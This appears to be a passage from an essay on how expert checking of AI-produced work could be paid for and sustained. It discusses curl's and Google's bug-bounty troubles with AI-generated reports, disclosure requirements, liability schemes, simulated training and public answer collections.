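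Experts could refuse to sell their corrections. Catalini and colleagues compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by selling whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody sold. That comparison doesn't always fit. Suppose one seller is enough to train a model, an expert can earn $50,000 by selling corrections, and the model will cost every expert in the field $80,000 of future income. An expert who is sure that all the others will refuse does better to refuse too, but one who expects anybody else to sell will lose the $80,000 anyway and may as well take the $50,000. In a field with thousands of qualified people around the world, somebody probably will sell, so the outcome is much the same as in a prisoner's dilemma.

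Some experts would be relieved if a model took over their checking. Since late October, curl's maintainers have handled reports of low and medium severity in public, including the reasoning behind each verdict. They often judge how serious a new report is by looking at recent ones, and a model could learn from the same record. They aren't paid extra to assess reports, so a model that did it reliably would give them more time to improve curl without reducing their income. Replacement threatens the income of experts who make a living by selling their judgement.

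### Which remedies people have tried

So far, overloaded reviewers have mostly tried to limit what they receive. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. The project later limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. Such limits protect reviewers but leave the faults in place. Someone who used AI tools to find a vulnerability in curl on 1 July had to wait nearly five weeks to report it, while an attacker with the same tools could have exploited it immediately.

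Removing the reward may reduce the number of bad submissions. Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026, and by April Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem. AI tools were also improving in those months, so the end of the bounty may not be the only reason. Google's experience suggests that it helped. Google was still offering rewards for faults in its open-source software in October, when a flood of AI submissions led it to pause the programme, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the pause to invalid reports that overwhelmed the reviewers.

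Another approach is to make people answer for what they submit. According to the technology news site LWN, curl asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning submitters didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only to some degree. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. This has a better chance there than at curl, because mathematicians publish under their own names and need their reputations for years. STOC's named authors and videos also rely on reputation.

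Legal liability would similarly give firms a reason to hire experts. In the earlier example, a firm that had to pay for all the damage would save $50 by spending $30 on a check. Catalini and colleagues also propose "Liability-as-a-Service", in which a company guarantees the results of agents' work and pays if they go wrong, which would give it good reason to employ expert checkers. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and agents' work has only a short record. An insurer would also collect years of premiums from an investment fund that looks sound until it collapses, leaving both the insurer and the fund falsely confident. Liability is therefore most promising where errors come to light quickly and can be traced to the firm responsible.

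None of this trains new experts. Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice for that. Some professions have long used it, and the paper gives mock trials as an example, but lawyers who do mock trials normally go on to junior jobs as well. Replacing those jobs with simulation would be much harder. If a simulator is half as realistic as real work, a trainee who loses 30 hours of contract review a week would need 60 hours a week in the simulator to make up for it. Apprentices traditionally covered the cost of their training by doing useful work for low wages, but clients have no use for simulated contracts, so somebody would have to pay for the simulator hours.

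A simulator's designer also has to know the right answer. Contracts with planted mistakes give trainees good practice at finding known kinds of mistakes. But experts are paid a premium mainly for handling cases that nobody has seen before, which a designer can't plant.

Publishing verified answers would save experts from repeating the same checks. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat collections of these answers as public goods, like roads, but their formulas show no benefit from doing so. In the formulas, public knowledge lowers the cost of automating a task but doesn't affect the cost of checking one, so publishing answers would widen the gap between the two costs. The formulas omit an important saving, which occurs each time someone reuses an answer key.

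Shared ground truth has more of a track record than insurance for agents. Examples include the public benchmarks and OSS-Fuzz, the collection of confirmed software bugs that Xiaomi used for training. But contamination and wrong answer keys affect any public collection, so somebody has to keep checking it after the initial enthusiasm fades.

Knuth has found that confirmation of correct work is the hardest help to get. While error reports were pouring in, his *Recent News* page also listed difficult exercises in which nobody had ever found a mistake. He thinks it more likely that nobody has checked them carefully than that they are all correct. He asks readers to work through an exercise and its answer and write in if they believe that both are completely correct. He offers a reward cheque for finding an error, but only thanks for confirming that there isn't one.
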